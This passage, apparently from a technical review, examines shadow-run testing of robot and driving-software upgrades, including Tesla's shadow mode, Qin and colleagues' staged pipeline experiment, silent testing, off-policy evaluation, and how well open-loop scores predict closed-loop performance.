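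The reviewers also need to judge the active version. Suppose the active version was wrong and the candidate right in 25 of the disagreements, and both choices were acceptable in the remaining 165. If both versions also made the same mistake in an unknown number of decisions, s, the candidate made 10 + s errors and the active version 25 + s. The candidate therefore made 15 fewer errors whatever s is, but the error rates depend on s. They are 0.10% for the candidate and 0.25% for the active version if s is 0, and 4.10% and 4.25% if s is 400.

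If the reviewers judge correctly, a shadow run can thus show which version makes fewer wrong choices without measuring how good either is. Even then, fewer errors may not mean less harm. Ten crushed cartons could cost more than 25 cartons that the active version needlessly left for a worker.

The candidate and the active version are likely to make the same errors when the candidate is a retrained copy of the active one, or when both learned from the same data and use the same camera. If low sun on a damp carton misleads both, they may choose the same bad grip. When they do, the divergence is zero, so the system stores nothing.

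The active version does carry out its choice, however, so the carton falls. Because the candidate made the same choice, that failure is evidence against both. Testers should therefore store every live failure, whether or not the two versions diverged. This will not catch a shared error that happens to do no damage. For example, both versions might propose swinging past a worker without slowing down, and the worker might stay where he is. A fixed speed limit near people or a separate detector with a different design could expose that error.

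Testers can also review a random sample of the cases in which the versions agree. This usually catches common errors but often misses rare ones. If 50 of the 9,800 agreed decisions were wrong, a random sample of 200 would have about a 36% chance of containing none of them.

### Which parts of the gap a shadow run closes

As in log replay, the candidate receives real inputs, including sensor errors. On the EDGAR van, Karle and colleagues projected the laser scanner's points onto the camera image and measured how far they missed a pole near the edge. The error was 2.9% of the image width when the van was standing still, 5.2% at 30 kilometres per hour and 6.8% at 50. Lens distortion caused the error at standstill, and unsynchronised triggering added to it as the van sped up. A shadow run on the van exposes the software to both effects and their interaction, which a simulator would have to model.

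In a shadow run, the candidate also encounters situations as often as they occur in live operation, but only those that arise during the run. A run in a dry week in June won't test it on wet cardboard, or in positions that the faster candidate may get into but the active version never reaches.

Running the candidate on the computer it will use after activation makes its timing more realistic. For example, it might normally answer within 60 milliseconds but need 130 while that computer is compressing video. But running both versions on one computer creates a heavier load than the candidate will face alone, so the test itself may cause some late answers. Moving the candidate to a separate, faster computer protects the active version but makes the candidate's timing look better than it is. To fully protect the active version and keep the timing realistic, engineers need a second computer of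 the same type with a similar load.

The candidate also receives the planner's actual requests, with their virtual walls and awkwardly stacked shelves. But the rest of the software still responds to the active version, so the run will not reveal the missing "aligned" signal that software-in-the-loop testing can catch. The run also does not directly show what the candidate's actions would have caused.

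### Tesla's shadow mode and what outsiders can check

Tesla described a narrow version of the method in a September 2016 post on using radar to detect obstacles. Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot* reproduces the post, and ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers* quotes the relevant passage. Radar can mistake an overhead sign or bridge for an obstacle when the road dips, and braking for it may annoy or injure the people in the car.

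Tesla planned for its cars to do nothing at first except note the positions of stationary objects. Each car's computer would compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare (the source gives no threshold), the cars would begin to brake mildly. Because the drivers' actions would serve as the check, Tesla could judge far more cases than a team of reviewers could.

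A month later Tesla announced a broader use. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, reported that the company would run its self-driving software in shadow mode to gather data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents. According to Teslarati, the software would log when it would have acted, without acting, for comparison with the driver's actions. The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot shadow mode autonomous regulations* (2016), an unofficial copy of a news report, adds that Tesla wanted to count false positives and false negatives, and quotes chief executive Elon Musk as wanting to show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars".

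Testers can use the log of a shadow run to count the times the software would have braked when the driver did not, and the times the driver braked when the software would not have. These counts need some care, because a driver may brake just to look for a parking space. To estimate an accident rate, testers also need to estimate what would have happened if the software had acted, which no log contains.

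Shadow mode seems to have been a routine part of Tesla's development by 2019. A viewer's notes on the company's Autonomy Day presentation that year, in the online discussion *Tesla Live Stream*, describe it as the stage at which Tesla deploys a newly trained model, tests how it performs in the real world and repeats the process. The notes are second-hand and contain no results.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that Tesla's AI chief made in July 2026 about the company's driverless taxis. The driving system was already controlling those cars, so the claim concerns performance after activation. Neither this claim nor the statements from 2016 and 2019 establish how Tesla uses shadow mode today.

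All these accounts of shadow mode originate with Tesla, so the press reports confirm what the company announced but are not independent evidence of how well the software performed. To check its performance, an outsider would need the logged proposals, the threshold for storing a case, the total distance driven and how each disagreement was judged. Even an accurate count of avoided accidents would be hard to interpret without the total distance.

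Karle and colleagues describe EDGAR's driving modes and hardware in detail and publish the parameters of its digital twin, so other researchers can check the sensor positions or rebuild the simulated van. Their published results cover the van's motion and sensors, but include no comparison of the software's proposals in ghost mode with the driver's actions. They document a way to carry out a shadow run safely, but do not report how many faults it finds.

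## An experiment on what shadow runs find after sandbox testing

Few researchers have measured what shadow runs find that sandbox testing misses. Qin and colleagues did so in an April 2026 experiment on their staged procedure for upgrading robot skills. They planted faults in new versions of a robot arm's skills and counted how many each stage caught. The arm and the "live" inputs to its shadow runs were both simulated, so the operator of a real arm can draw only limited conclusions from the counts.

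### Seven stages and four checks

A candidate goes through the following stages.

1. **Registration.** The candidate enters a version registry, where the planner cannot call it.
2. **Compatibility checks.** Four checks compare it with the active version and with the machine's safety rules.
3. **Sandbox.** It performs standard tasks in isolation, then repeats them with added noise, delays and failed tools.
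4. **Shadow run.** It receives the same inputs as the active version but does not control the task.
5. **Activation.** It takes control if its results meet thresholds, which are stricter for a robot that works near people.
6. **Monitoring.** The system watches for worse performance, broken rules and unusual behaviour.
7. **Rollback and audit.** The system restores the previous version if necessary and keeps a record of what happened.

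The four checks in the second stage correspond to the four failures that can follow when a new version goes straight into use:

- The *interface* check asks whether the rest of the software can still call the skill. It compares inputs, outputs, dependencies and the conditions that must hold before and after the skill runs. The warehouse candidate's missing "aligned" signal should fail this check.
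- The *policy* check concerns the machine's safety rules, not its learned policy. It estimates what fraction of the things the candidate might do fall under an existing rule.
- The *behaviour* check compares the two versions on six quantities from test runs: success, time taken, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. A candidate can fail it while succeeding more often than the active version.
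- The *recovery* check asks whether the system could still recognise a failure, abort safely, fall back on another skill or return to the old version.

The system acts on each check separately instead of averaging the results into a single verdict. It rejects a candidate that fails the interface check. If a candidate fails the policy check, the system either rejects it or refers it to a person. A candidate that fails on behaviour may continue only in the sandbox or a shadow run. If recovery looks fragile, the candidate can take control only with a rollback ready.

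Qin and colleagues illustrate the checks with a grasping skill much like the warehouse candidate. The new version of the skill grips 40% harder and skips the alignment check. Every grasp stays below the force limit, so a program that inspects one action at a time finds nothing wrong. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the old rollback routine depended on the alignment step. Qin and colleagues expect the behaviour and recovery checks to flag this version before activation.

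### Eight faults, used three times

The simulated arm had three skills: grasping an object, aligning it with a slot or marker, and placing it in a marked area. For each skill, the researchers made six good candidates and eight faulty ones. They planned two faults of each of four kinds: a changed interface, wider permissions, worse behaviour and weaker recovery.

Across the three skills, the compatibility checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and none of the 18 good ones. The three skills don't provide independent evidence, because the researchers made the same changes to each and the scores were identical. In effect, they tested eight faults three times, and the checks caught six of the eight. The checks caught the same six every time the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, which fix the simulator's random choices.

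The blocked candidates failed the checks designed for them. Those with a changed interface scored 0.50 on the interface check, below the threshold of 0.95, and those with wider permissions scored 0.83 on the policy check, below the threshold of 0.90. The remaining two faulty candidates appear in the published scores as "marginal" rather than as recovery faults. All candidates scored at least 0.97 on recovery, above the threshold of 0.80, so the recovery check blocked none.

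Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may look effective because they built the faults to violate those checks. They reply that the two marginal candidates scored close to the good ones and passed, so not all the faults were easy to catch. Even so, there was a clear gap between the good candidates' combined scores, which were about 0.997 or higher, and the marginal ones' scores of 0.961 and 0.963. When the researchers raised every threshold by 10%, the checks caught all eight faults without rejecting any good candidates. Faults that arise by accident in training may not score so clearly below good candidates, and the researchers call testing these an important next step.

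With every threshold lowered by 10%, the checks caught only three of the eight faults, but no unsafe candidate went into use, presumably because later stages stopped the rest. This supports using several stages, at least for these faults.

The reported false-accept rates are harder to interpret. The paper defines this rate as the share of faulty candidates that the system activates. In a separate test of three deployment settings, the pipeline intercepted every faulty candidate, so the rate should have been zero, but the reported rates were 54% to 64%. The researchers explain that stricter settings reject more candidates, including some good ones, which would make the figure a false-*reject* rate. In that case, the pipeline rejected more than half of the good upgrades even in its most permissive setting. A warehouse operator would want to know that before adopting the pipeline, but the researchers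 do not address the discrepancy.

### What the sandbox and the shadow run caught

The sandbox accounted for 60% of detections and the shadow run for the other 40%. The table gives average detections per seed.

| Kind of fault | Found in the sandbox | Found only in the shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drifting towards or past the safety rules | 24 | 17 |
| Stalls that end in a timeout | 18 | about 7 |
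| Weaker recovery | 6 | 0 |
| Unstable retrying | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 48 | about 32 |

Qin and colleagues give no figure for stalls found only in the shadow run, but the 60:40 split implies about 7.

The 40% is a share of detections, not of faulty candidates. There were about 80 detections per seed and only 24 faulty candidates, so some candidates must have produced several detections each. The percentage also leaves out any fault that both stages missed. The researchers define a measure that would include such faults, the share of faults appearing after activation that the shadow run had already revealed. They don't report its value or how often the shadow run raised a false alarm.

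A larger problem is that the inputs came from PyBullet, a physics simulator, so the experiment compares two simulated settings. A shadow run on a real shelf would expose the candidate to conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as glare and worn grippers. The researchers attribute the extra detections to more realistic timing and a richer task context in the shadow run. If they are right, they could have added both to the sandbox tests, which might then have revealed the unstable retrying without a shadow run.

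Some of the extra detections may also come from more testing, since a second series of sandbox runs with new random conditions would probably have found something new too. The experiment did not include a second series, so it cannot separate the benefit of a shadow run from that of longer testing.

The result for unstable retrying is the most striking in the table, but it is also the hardest to apply to a real arm, where a shadowed candidate has no failed grasp to retry. In this experiment, the candidate could retry because it acted in a parallel simulator. Engineers would have to add such a simulator to the warehouse arm to observe this fault, and their results would depend on its physics. The 17 detections involving safety rules should carry over more easily, because testers can compare a proposed force or path with a limit without carrying it out.

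Qin and colleagues call the lack of real hardware a significant limitation and concede that the gap between simulation and reality is exactly what a shadow run is supposed to catch. They defend their choice because in simulation they knew which candidates were faulty, they could repeat the experiment many times, and differences between physical machines could not confuse the results. These are good reasons for testing whether the software handles known faults correctly, but they do not make the 40% an estimate of what a shadow run would find in a warehouse. The researchers next propose a small trial on a real robot with one skill and two or three candidates.

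It is also unclear how much physics the main experiment included. The researchers report that the sandbox took about 3 milliseconds per candidate and the shadow run about 4, and that a complete comparison for one seed took 89 milliseconds. They also report that testing a single candidate in the PyBullet environment took 2 to 5 seconds. The faster times must come from a simpler simulation, and the paper does not make clear which simulation produced the main results. Results from a simulation that finishes a shadow run in 4 milliseconds would be weak evidence about timing faults.

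### Safety and success over repeated upgrades

The researchers next compared three ways of handling a series of upgrades. One arm kept its original skills, one adopted every candidate immediately, and one used the pipeline. The table gives results after six rounds, averaged over 15 seeds. The *p*-value compares the pipeline with immediate replacement. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods really performed the same.

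| Result | No upgrades | Immediate replacement | Pipeline | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% | 0.094 |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a safety rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% | 0.016 |

An unsafe activation is one that leads to unsafe execution. The pipeline had none in the final round with any of the 15 seeds, which is a clear result for this set of faults. The 60% figure for immediate replacement is much less informative, because that method activates every candidate, including the faulty ones the researchers planted, which made up 8 of the 14 candidates for each skill (57%). If only one upgrade in fifty were faulty, immediate replacement would look far safer.

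The 60% also does not mean that danger built up over the rounds, since the rate had been 100% in the fourth round. The standard deviation of the 60% was 49 percentage points, which is what nine seeds at 100% and six at 0% would produce. Each seed's result therefore seems to have depended on whether the last candidate happened to be faulty.

Qin and colleagues describe the 5.5-point difference in task success as a loss caused by the pipeline, and they do not treat the *p*-value of 0.094 as evidence that the loss is zero. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 11.2 points worse than immediate replacement to 0.6 points better. They estimate that settling the question would take 25 to 30 seeds.

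Compared with making no upgrades, immediate replacement raised the success rate by 7.4 points and the pipeline raised it by 1.9, so the pipeline kept only about a quarter of the improvement. That fits poorly with the researchers' claim that it preserves most of the benefit of upgrading. Results varied so much between seeds that the true share could be considerably higher or lower, but these figures don't justify assuming that the pipeline provides safety with little loss in success rate.

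In a separate experiment, the researchers activated candidates and then disturbed them with sensor noise, slower motors or a different mix of objects. Rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of 240 attempts. The rest failed even though PyBullet can restore an earlier state instantly, which a real arm holding a carton cannot do.

The paper's descriptions of its experiments are not fully consistent. The experimental set-up specifies 5 seeds and 8 rounds of upgrades, the abstract and main results give 15 seeds and 6 rounds, and the timing figures refer to 5 rounds. Some of these numbers may come from different experiments or an earlier draft, but the researchers do not explain the differences, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess or consult the published code.

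### Removing one stage at a time

To estimate what each stage contributes, Qin and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Removed from the pipeline | Unsafe activations | Tasks completed | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 67.7% | 79.6% |
| Recovery check | 4.0% | 67.5% | 58.3% |
| Shadow run | 6.2% | 67.2% | 74.1% |
| Rollback | 8.3% | 66.2% | 4.2% |
| Monitoring | 10.4% | 66.8% | 52.1% |
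| Sandbox | 12.5% | 66.5% | 66.7% |

Without the shadow run, unsafe activations rose from 0 to 6.2% while task success fell by only half a point, so a developer who looked only at task success would hardly notice the missing stage. Removing the sandbox increased unsafe activations by twice as much. The researchers nevertheless write that losing the sandbox is less serious than losing monitoring or rollback, which is true for successful rollbacks but not for unsafe activations.

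The researchers measured only the first row directly and calculated the others from recordings of the full pipeline. For the row without a shadow run, they treated the candidates flagged in the shadow run as if they had been activated, and used their shadow recordings to work out what they would have done in control. This is partly circular, because the same recording determines both whether a candidate is flagged and whether its activation counts as unsafe. The calculation also assumes that a candidate behaves the same way in control as it did in the shadow run, which is one of the main things testers do not know about a physical machine.

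The researchers defend the method by pointing out that each stage acts on the output of the one before, so the effect of skipping a stage can be calculated afterwards. They concede that this misses interactions between stages. They also report rerunning two versions, one without the shadow run and one without monitoring, on five seeds, with every result within 2 percentage points of the calculated one. An error of that size would leave the 6.2% well above zero. But their discussion of limitations lists independent reruns of the same two versions as future work, so it is unclear how complete the reported reruns were.

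The researchers also do not say what happened to a quarter of the faults in each calculated version. The faults caught and the faults accepted add up to 75% of the total.

### Counts from physical machines

A limited search found no field study, on a robot, a car or any other physical system, that counts the faults a shadow run caught after simulation. The accounts of Tesla's shadow mode and the EDGAR van contain no such count either.

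In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, a later paper from the same group, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) ran 100 upgrades on another simulated arm and found that its certified digital identity stayed the same throughout. They describe the validation and shadow stages as "deterministic dictionary writes", meaning that the software only updated its own records. That is enough to test the identity scheme, but it provides no evidence about what a shadow run detects. They, too, leave physical hardware to future work.

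The nearest real-world figures come from a track test in which a self-driving car was in control. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes choosing scenarios in a simulator and then staging them with a real car. In eight runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, the car broke the safety requirement five times and had one collision. In scenarios that had been safe or marginally safe in simulation, it met the requirement in 93.3% of runs, but one of those runs was a near miss, with a smallest distance of 1.94 metres on the track compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

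These figures show that a simulator can reveal real failures and still give a badly wrong estimate of the safety margin. They cannot show what a shadow run would have caught, because the car carried out its own actions in scenarios the testers had chosen. To measure this for the warehouse arm, engineers would have to record every fault that a shadow run found in candidates that had already passed in simulation. They would then have to keep recording after activation, because the faults the shadow run missed would appear only once the candidates were moving real cartons.

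## What a shadow run can and cannot establish

Without counts from physical machines, the case for shadow runs rests mainly on an argument with four premises:

1. Some of a candidate's faults appear only on live inputs.
2. The sandbox does not produce those inputs.
3. A shadow run does.
4. The fault shows in the action that the candidate proposes.

If all four premises hold for a fault, a shadow run can reveal it before it does any damage. They hold for the warehouse candidate's trouble with low sun on damp cardboard. Nobody simulated that combination, it occurs at the loading door on any sunny evening after rain, and the candidate proposes a grip that is visibly in the wrong place. The fourth premise fails when the candidate would crush a carton, unless somebody has already set a limit on grip force.

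### Whether live inputs reveal anything new

The first premise is too strong if it means that only live operation could produce the input, because an engineer who knows about sun on damp cardboard can simulate it. The argument needs only a condition that nobody thought of or modelled well, and ordinary conditions can matter. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a small robot arm and drop it in a basket. The training demonstrations took place in light of about 500 lux, but most of the tests took place in the room's dimmer everyday light. One group of policies got the arm moving in 2 of 50 runs in the dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light.

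The second premise describes one sandbox at one time. Whenever engineers turn a disagreement from a shadow run into a simulated scenario, the premise becomes less true for the next candidate, which is good. The 40% of detections that Qin and colleagues credit to their shadow run cannot support this premise, because a simulator supplied the inputs to both stages.

A shadow run also tests the system only on situations that occur during the run. If a situation arises at random about once a month, a one-week run has a 79% chance of missing it. A three-month run has a 5% chance of missing it, but the warehouse may have changed its cartons by then.

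### The missing consequences

A shadow run provides strong evidence about faults that evaluators can identify without knowing what would have happened if the candidate's proposal had been carried out. Examples include answering too late, exceeding a force limit or aiming at empty air.

Other faults lie in what an action leads to, and a shadow run is seriously weak at finding these because it is open-loop. As in log replay, once the candidate would have acted differently, the recording shows only what followed from the active version's action. Suppose the candidate would have gripped a carton 2 centimetres off-centre. That grip is never carried out, so the log cannot show whether it would have held, dropped or crushed the carton. If the crooked lift would have dragged a neighbouring carton askew, the candidate never receives an image of the result. Similarly, a worker who would have flinched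 at the candidate's faster swing does not react, because the swing never happens.

A shadow run can understate how often a candidate would fail, because the active version controls the conditions the candidate sees. In an invented example, a candidate drops 1% of cartons from a tidy shelf and 20% from an untidy one. Its picks leave a tidy shelf untidy 2% of the time and an untidy shelf tidy 10% of the time. If it were in control, it would face an untidy shelf one-sixth of the time and drop about 4.2% of cartons. During the shadow run, the active version keeps the shelf tidy, so even a reviewer who could tell from each proposal whether the carton would fall would estimate a drop rate of 1%.

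*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) treats the same problem formally for robots that work with people. An offline test scores the robot against a fixed record of a person's behaviour, although in practice the person and the robot adapt to each other. In the paper's model of drift, the robot makes an error with probability ε at each step, and every error raises the later probability by k. On average, each step therefore multiplies the error rate by 1 + k until the rate nears its ceiling of 1. The expected number of errors over H steps is about

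ε[(1 + k)^H − 1] / k,

whereas a test that ignores drift gives εH. With ε = 0.01, k = 0.02 and 100 steps, that is 3.1 errors instead of 1.

A shadow run's log can make a dangerous delay in braking look minor. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary queue 50 metres ahead. The driver immediately brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops with 10 metres to spare. The shadowed candidate would have started braking one second later. The car would then have been 30 metres from the queue, still travelling at 20 metres per second, and would have needed to brake at 6.7 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it.

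But the sensors are on the driver's car, which by then has slowed to 15 metres per second and is 32.5 metres from the queue. Braking at 3.5 metres per second squared is now enough. The candidate proposes roughly that, which is correct for the inputs it receives. The log shows one second of disagreement, after which both versions propose braking.

### Who was right

The disagreement over braking does not show that the driver was right. If the queue started moving two seconds later, the driver may have braked unnecessarily and the candidate's delay may have been the better choice. Only the driver's choice has a known result, and a reviewer who knows that the driver stopped safely may count the disagreement against the candidate for that reason alone.

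An older version is an even stranger standard of correctness, since developers build the candidate hoping to improve on it. The two versions will disagree more as the candidate improves, and often both will be right. *WorldToken* (2026), a paper on training robots by imitation, notes that valid actions can differ even in their timing and pattern of contact.

Reviewers can settle some disagreements between versions by looking at what happened afterwards. A distant queue of traffic would probably have moved the same way whichever version was driving, so its recorded movement can help show whether braking later would have been safe.

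### Driving a virtual vehicle onward

*Virtual assessment of automation in field operation*, also called *silent testing*, makes that calculation on the road. The candidate controls a virtual car that starts from the live scene and drives on from there. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner introduced the approach, and Wang (2021) developed and implemented it in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*. The main steps are as follows.

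1. As in any shadow run, a person or an earlier automated system drives the real car. A virtual car starts from the same scene.
2. The candidate makes its own decisions, and the virtual car moves accordingly. Its position and speed gradually depart from those of the real car.
3. A coordinate transformation converts the positions of detected objects to the virtual car's point of view. If p is an object's position relative to the real car, d is the virtual car's displacement and θ is the difference in heading, the new position is R(−θ)(p − d), where R is a rotation.
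4. A criticality index measures how dangerous the virtual car's situation has become. When it sets off a trigger, the system can save the scene together with the preceding seconds, which are still in a *ring buffer*, a memory that continually overwrites its oldest contents.
5. The virtual car runs for a limited *lifetime*, and the *birth cycle* sets how often a new one starts from the real car's current state.

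In the braking example, the virtual car is 2.5 metres ahead of the real one after a second. The transformation therefore puts the queue 30 metres away instead of 32.5, and the virtual car is still travelling at 20 metres per second. The candidate now has to brake from the position and speed that resulted from its own delay, and the log will record whether it brakes hard enough.

Engineers can also use later observations to correct earlier ones. Suppose the sensors report a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and the candidate chooses an emergency stop, but at 20 metres the "pedestrian" turns out to be a litter bin. Engineers can correct the earlier record and conclude that the stop was a mistake. If the sensors instead detect a real pedestrian only at 20 metres, engineers can add her to the earlier record and check whether the virtual car was approaching her too fast. Engineers can make these corrections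 only afterwards, so they improve the assessment of the candidate's decisions but not the decisions themselves.

The published results demonstrate the method but do not include detection rates. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) illustrates it with two simulated cases and one real one, and reports that the triggers found critical scenarios. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) describes field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road, in which several virtual cars ran at once from different initial states. This widened the range of situations and exposed unsafe ones that a single virtual car might have missed, particularly where the sensors tended to detect objects that were not there.

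A transformation cannot add what the real sensors never detected. If a parked van hides a child from the real car, the child is also missing from the virtual car's scene, even if the virtual car has already passed the van. Other drivers react to the real car, so they don't brake when the virtual car cuts in. A longer lifetime for the virtual car reveals more consequences but gives these errors more time to grow.

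In *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017) address the second problem with reactive re-simulation. The simulation starts from the real scene and is based on what the surrounding drivers seem to intend. Koenig and colleagues call this a solution to the open-loop problem, but the reactions are still modelled, and their results concern identifying intentions and assessing criticality.

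Silent testing would help less with the warehouse arm. Engineers could move a virtual gripper through the live scene until it reached the carton, but the outcome after contact would depend on friction and stiffness, which simulators often get wrong.

### Scoring nearby states

Testers can also prepare in advance the states that a candidate's errors might lead to. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage test for driving planners, the programs that choose a car's path.

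In the first stage, the planner receives a real recorded observation and proposes a path for the next 4 seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along that path and scores it on criteria such as collisions and progress. For the second stage, the researchers rendered camera images in advance from positions around the point that the human driver reached after 4 seconds. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to 2 metres from the driver's position, and 5 metres apart along the road. The planner proposes a new path from each position i and receives a score sᵢ.

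Positions near the end of the planner's first path count most. With x̂ for that endpoint and xᵢ for a rendered position, the weight and the final score are

wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²) and s = s₁ · (Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ),

where s₁ is the score from the first stage and σ² is usually 0.1. Suppose three rendered positions lie 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 metres from the endpoint, and the planner scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 from them. If the distances are in metres, their shares of the weight are about 55%, 43% and 3%. The second stage then gives 0.75, and a first-stage score of 0.95 brings the total to 0.71. The planner loses little for failing at a position it would probably not have reached.

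Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners' scores on a two-stage test with their closed-loop results in nuPlan, a driving simulator. The correlation (Pearson's r) was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a one-stage test. The two-stage test needed about 13 runs of the planner per scenario, while closed-loop simulation needed 80. Rendering quality seems to explain little of the second stage's difficulty. One planner scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions, and 44.2 on images rendered from displaced positions.

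The method mainly tests recovery from modest errors. Cao and colleagues remove any starting position that already involves a collision or lies off the road, so the planner never starts from the results of its worst mistakes. Rendered positions are 5 metres apart along the road, so the nearest one can be 2.5 metres from where the car would be, and the weights given to these positions add up to one regardless of that distance. The researchers do not claim that the scores predict performance on real roads, since their comparison was with another simulator.

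Engineers could use stored disagreements from a shadow run as first-stage observations. Preparing a scene took one to two hours of computing, so they would have to choose carefully which disagreements to use.

### Reweighting recorded outcomes

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how well another would perform, without new trials. Its best-known form needs no simulator. It gives more weight to a recorded outcome if the candidate policy would have been more likely than the active one to take the action that led to it.

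Write μ(a | s) for the probability that the active version takes action a in situation s, and π(a | s) for the candidate's probability. If rᵢ is the result of the i-th of n recorded decisions, the estimate of the candidate's average result is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | sᵢ)] · rᵢ.

The ratio π/μ is the *importance weight*. The active version produces each action with probability μ, so multiplying by π/μ leaves π, the probability that the candidate would have produced it. The estimate is therefore right on average. A shadow run supplies the required data if both versions log their probabilities.

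Suppose the active version grips from above 80% of the time and from the side 20% of the time, choosing at random. In 1,000 picks, it succeeds in 720 of 800 grips from above and 190 of 200 from the side. The candidate would grip from above only 30% of the time. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so the estimate is

(0.375 × 720 + 3.5 × 190) / 1,000 = 0.935.

This is the right answer for a policy that mixes a 90% grip and a 95% grip in those proportions, and the arm never had to carry out the candidate's choices.

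Now suppose the candidate uses the old, aligned grip on 30% of cartons and its new, harder grip on the other 70%, while the active version always uses the old one. Each of the 1,000 records has a weight of 0.3. If 900 of those picks succeeded, the estimate is 0.27, whether the new grip always works or always crushes the carton. The true success rate could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common adjustment, gives 90%, which is just the active version's success rate. More data cannot help, because μ is zero for the new grip and no record contains a result for it.

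This is usual in an upgrade, because many policies always choose the same action in the same situation, which gives every alternative a probability of zero. Developers could make the active version occasionally try the harder grip, but then a real arm would be carrying out the candidate's action, and the test would no longer be a shadow run.

Recorded runs of long tasks reveal less about the candidate, even when the active version tries every action, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose that at every step the active version chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. By a standard approximation, 10,000 recorded runs of 50 steps are worth about 1,400 runs of the candidate itself, while 10,000 runs of 200 steps are worth about four.

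Some off-policy methods, such as SoftOPC, avoid these weights. SoftOPC compares learned value estimates for actions from successful attempts with those for actions in general. *Physical AI* reports that SoftOPC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success across 15 models whose real success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. But a correct ranking does not give the candidate's success rate, and the learned value is an extrapolation for any grip that is not in the logs.

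### How open-loop scores compare with closed-loop results

Researchers have measured how much the open loop matters by scoring policies on recorded data and then letting the same policies act. Most of these studies use human demonstrations rather than live inputs, so they test only one part of a shadow run. They still show what can happen when testers judge a policy by how closely its proposals match someone else's actions.

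In driving, how well open-loop results predict closed-loop performance depends heavily on the score used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published results for seven systems and found no reliable relation between distance from the recorded human path and closed-loop performance. UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst closed-loop score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but recalculating it from the printed values gives about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

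NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that measures collisions, road departures and progress. Across eight systems, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. However, SafeDrive, the most cautious system, fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth in closed-loop testing. The paper attributes this drop to penalties for slow driving, but it also says that the closed-loop rules used for these results count slow driving separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

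*NAVSIM* (2024) compared its benchmark's open-loop scores with closed-loop runs of different lengths. The two agreed more closely when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as one would expect if a policy's own actions gradually take it away from the recorded situation.

Open-loop error has been a poor guide to which robot arm policy works best. For six saved versions of policies for Google's robots, *Physical AI* reports an average correlation (r) of only 0.31 between low action error and real success, compared with 0.92 between simulated success in SIMPLER and real success. *AutoEval* (2025), which automates trials on real robots, also found a weak relation between open-loop error and real success across five policies. In *HEIR* (2026), however, three models ranked the same offline as in 60 real trials each, where they succeeded 68%, 60% and 37% of the time, but with only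 three models the match may be chance.

Those comparisons mix very different policies, whereas an upgrade often involves comparing two versions of the same policy. Open-loop scores can predict closed-loop performance better within a family of models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites research by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a power law as one family of models grew, though the relation did not hold between families. In *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023), a robot's real performance improved as error fell across successive saved versions of its policy.

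Even within a family, the result depends on what the developers changed. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 27 policies in simulation. They calculated the usual error over whole demonstrations and a second error over only the moments that decide the task, such as grasping or inserting an object. For the second error, they also allowed for small timing differences and smoothed the actions as the robot's software would. The table gives rank correlations between error and success, so −1 is ideal.

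| What differed between the policies | Error over the whole task | Error at critical moments |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Vision-language model used | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Overall architecture | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| All 27 policies | −0.61 | −0.87 |

When only the amount of training data varied, policies with a *higher* error over the whole task tended to succeed more often. Each group contained only three to five policies, but across all 27, choosing the one with the lowest ordinary error would have given a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best policy's. Choosing by the second score would have selected the best policy. For the warehouse arm, this supports a stricter divergence threshold just before contact.

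Huang and colleagues also tested policies on a real arm. The scores were less reliable when different people had recorded the training and validation data, because a policy could lose marks for not copying the style of the person who recorded the validation data. The same could happen in a shadow run if the human operator's habits differ from those in the candidate's training data. Their restricted score still misses valid approaches that are absent from the demonstrations, and they do not offer it as a substitute for letting the robot act.

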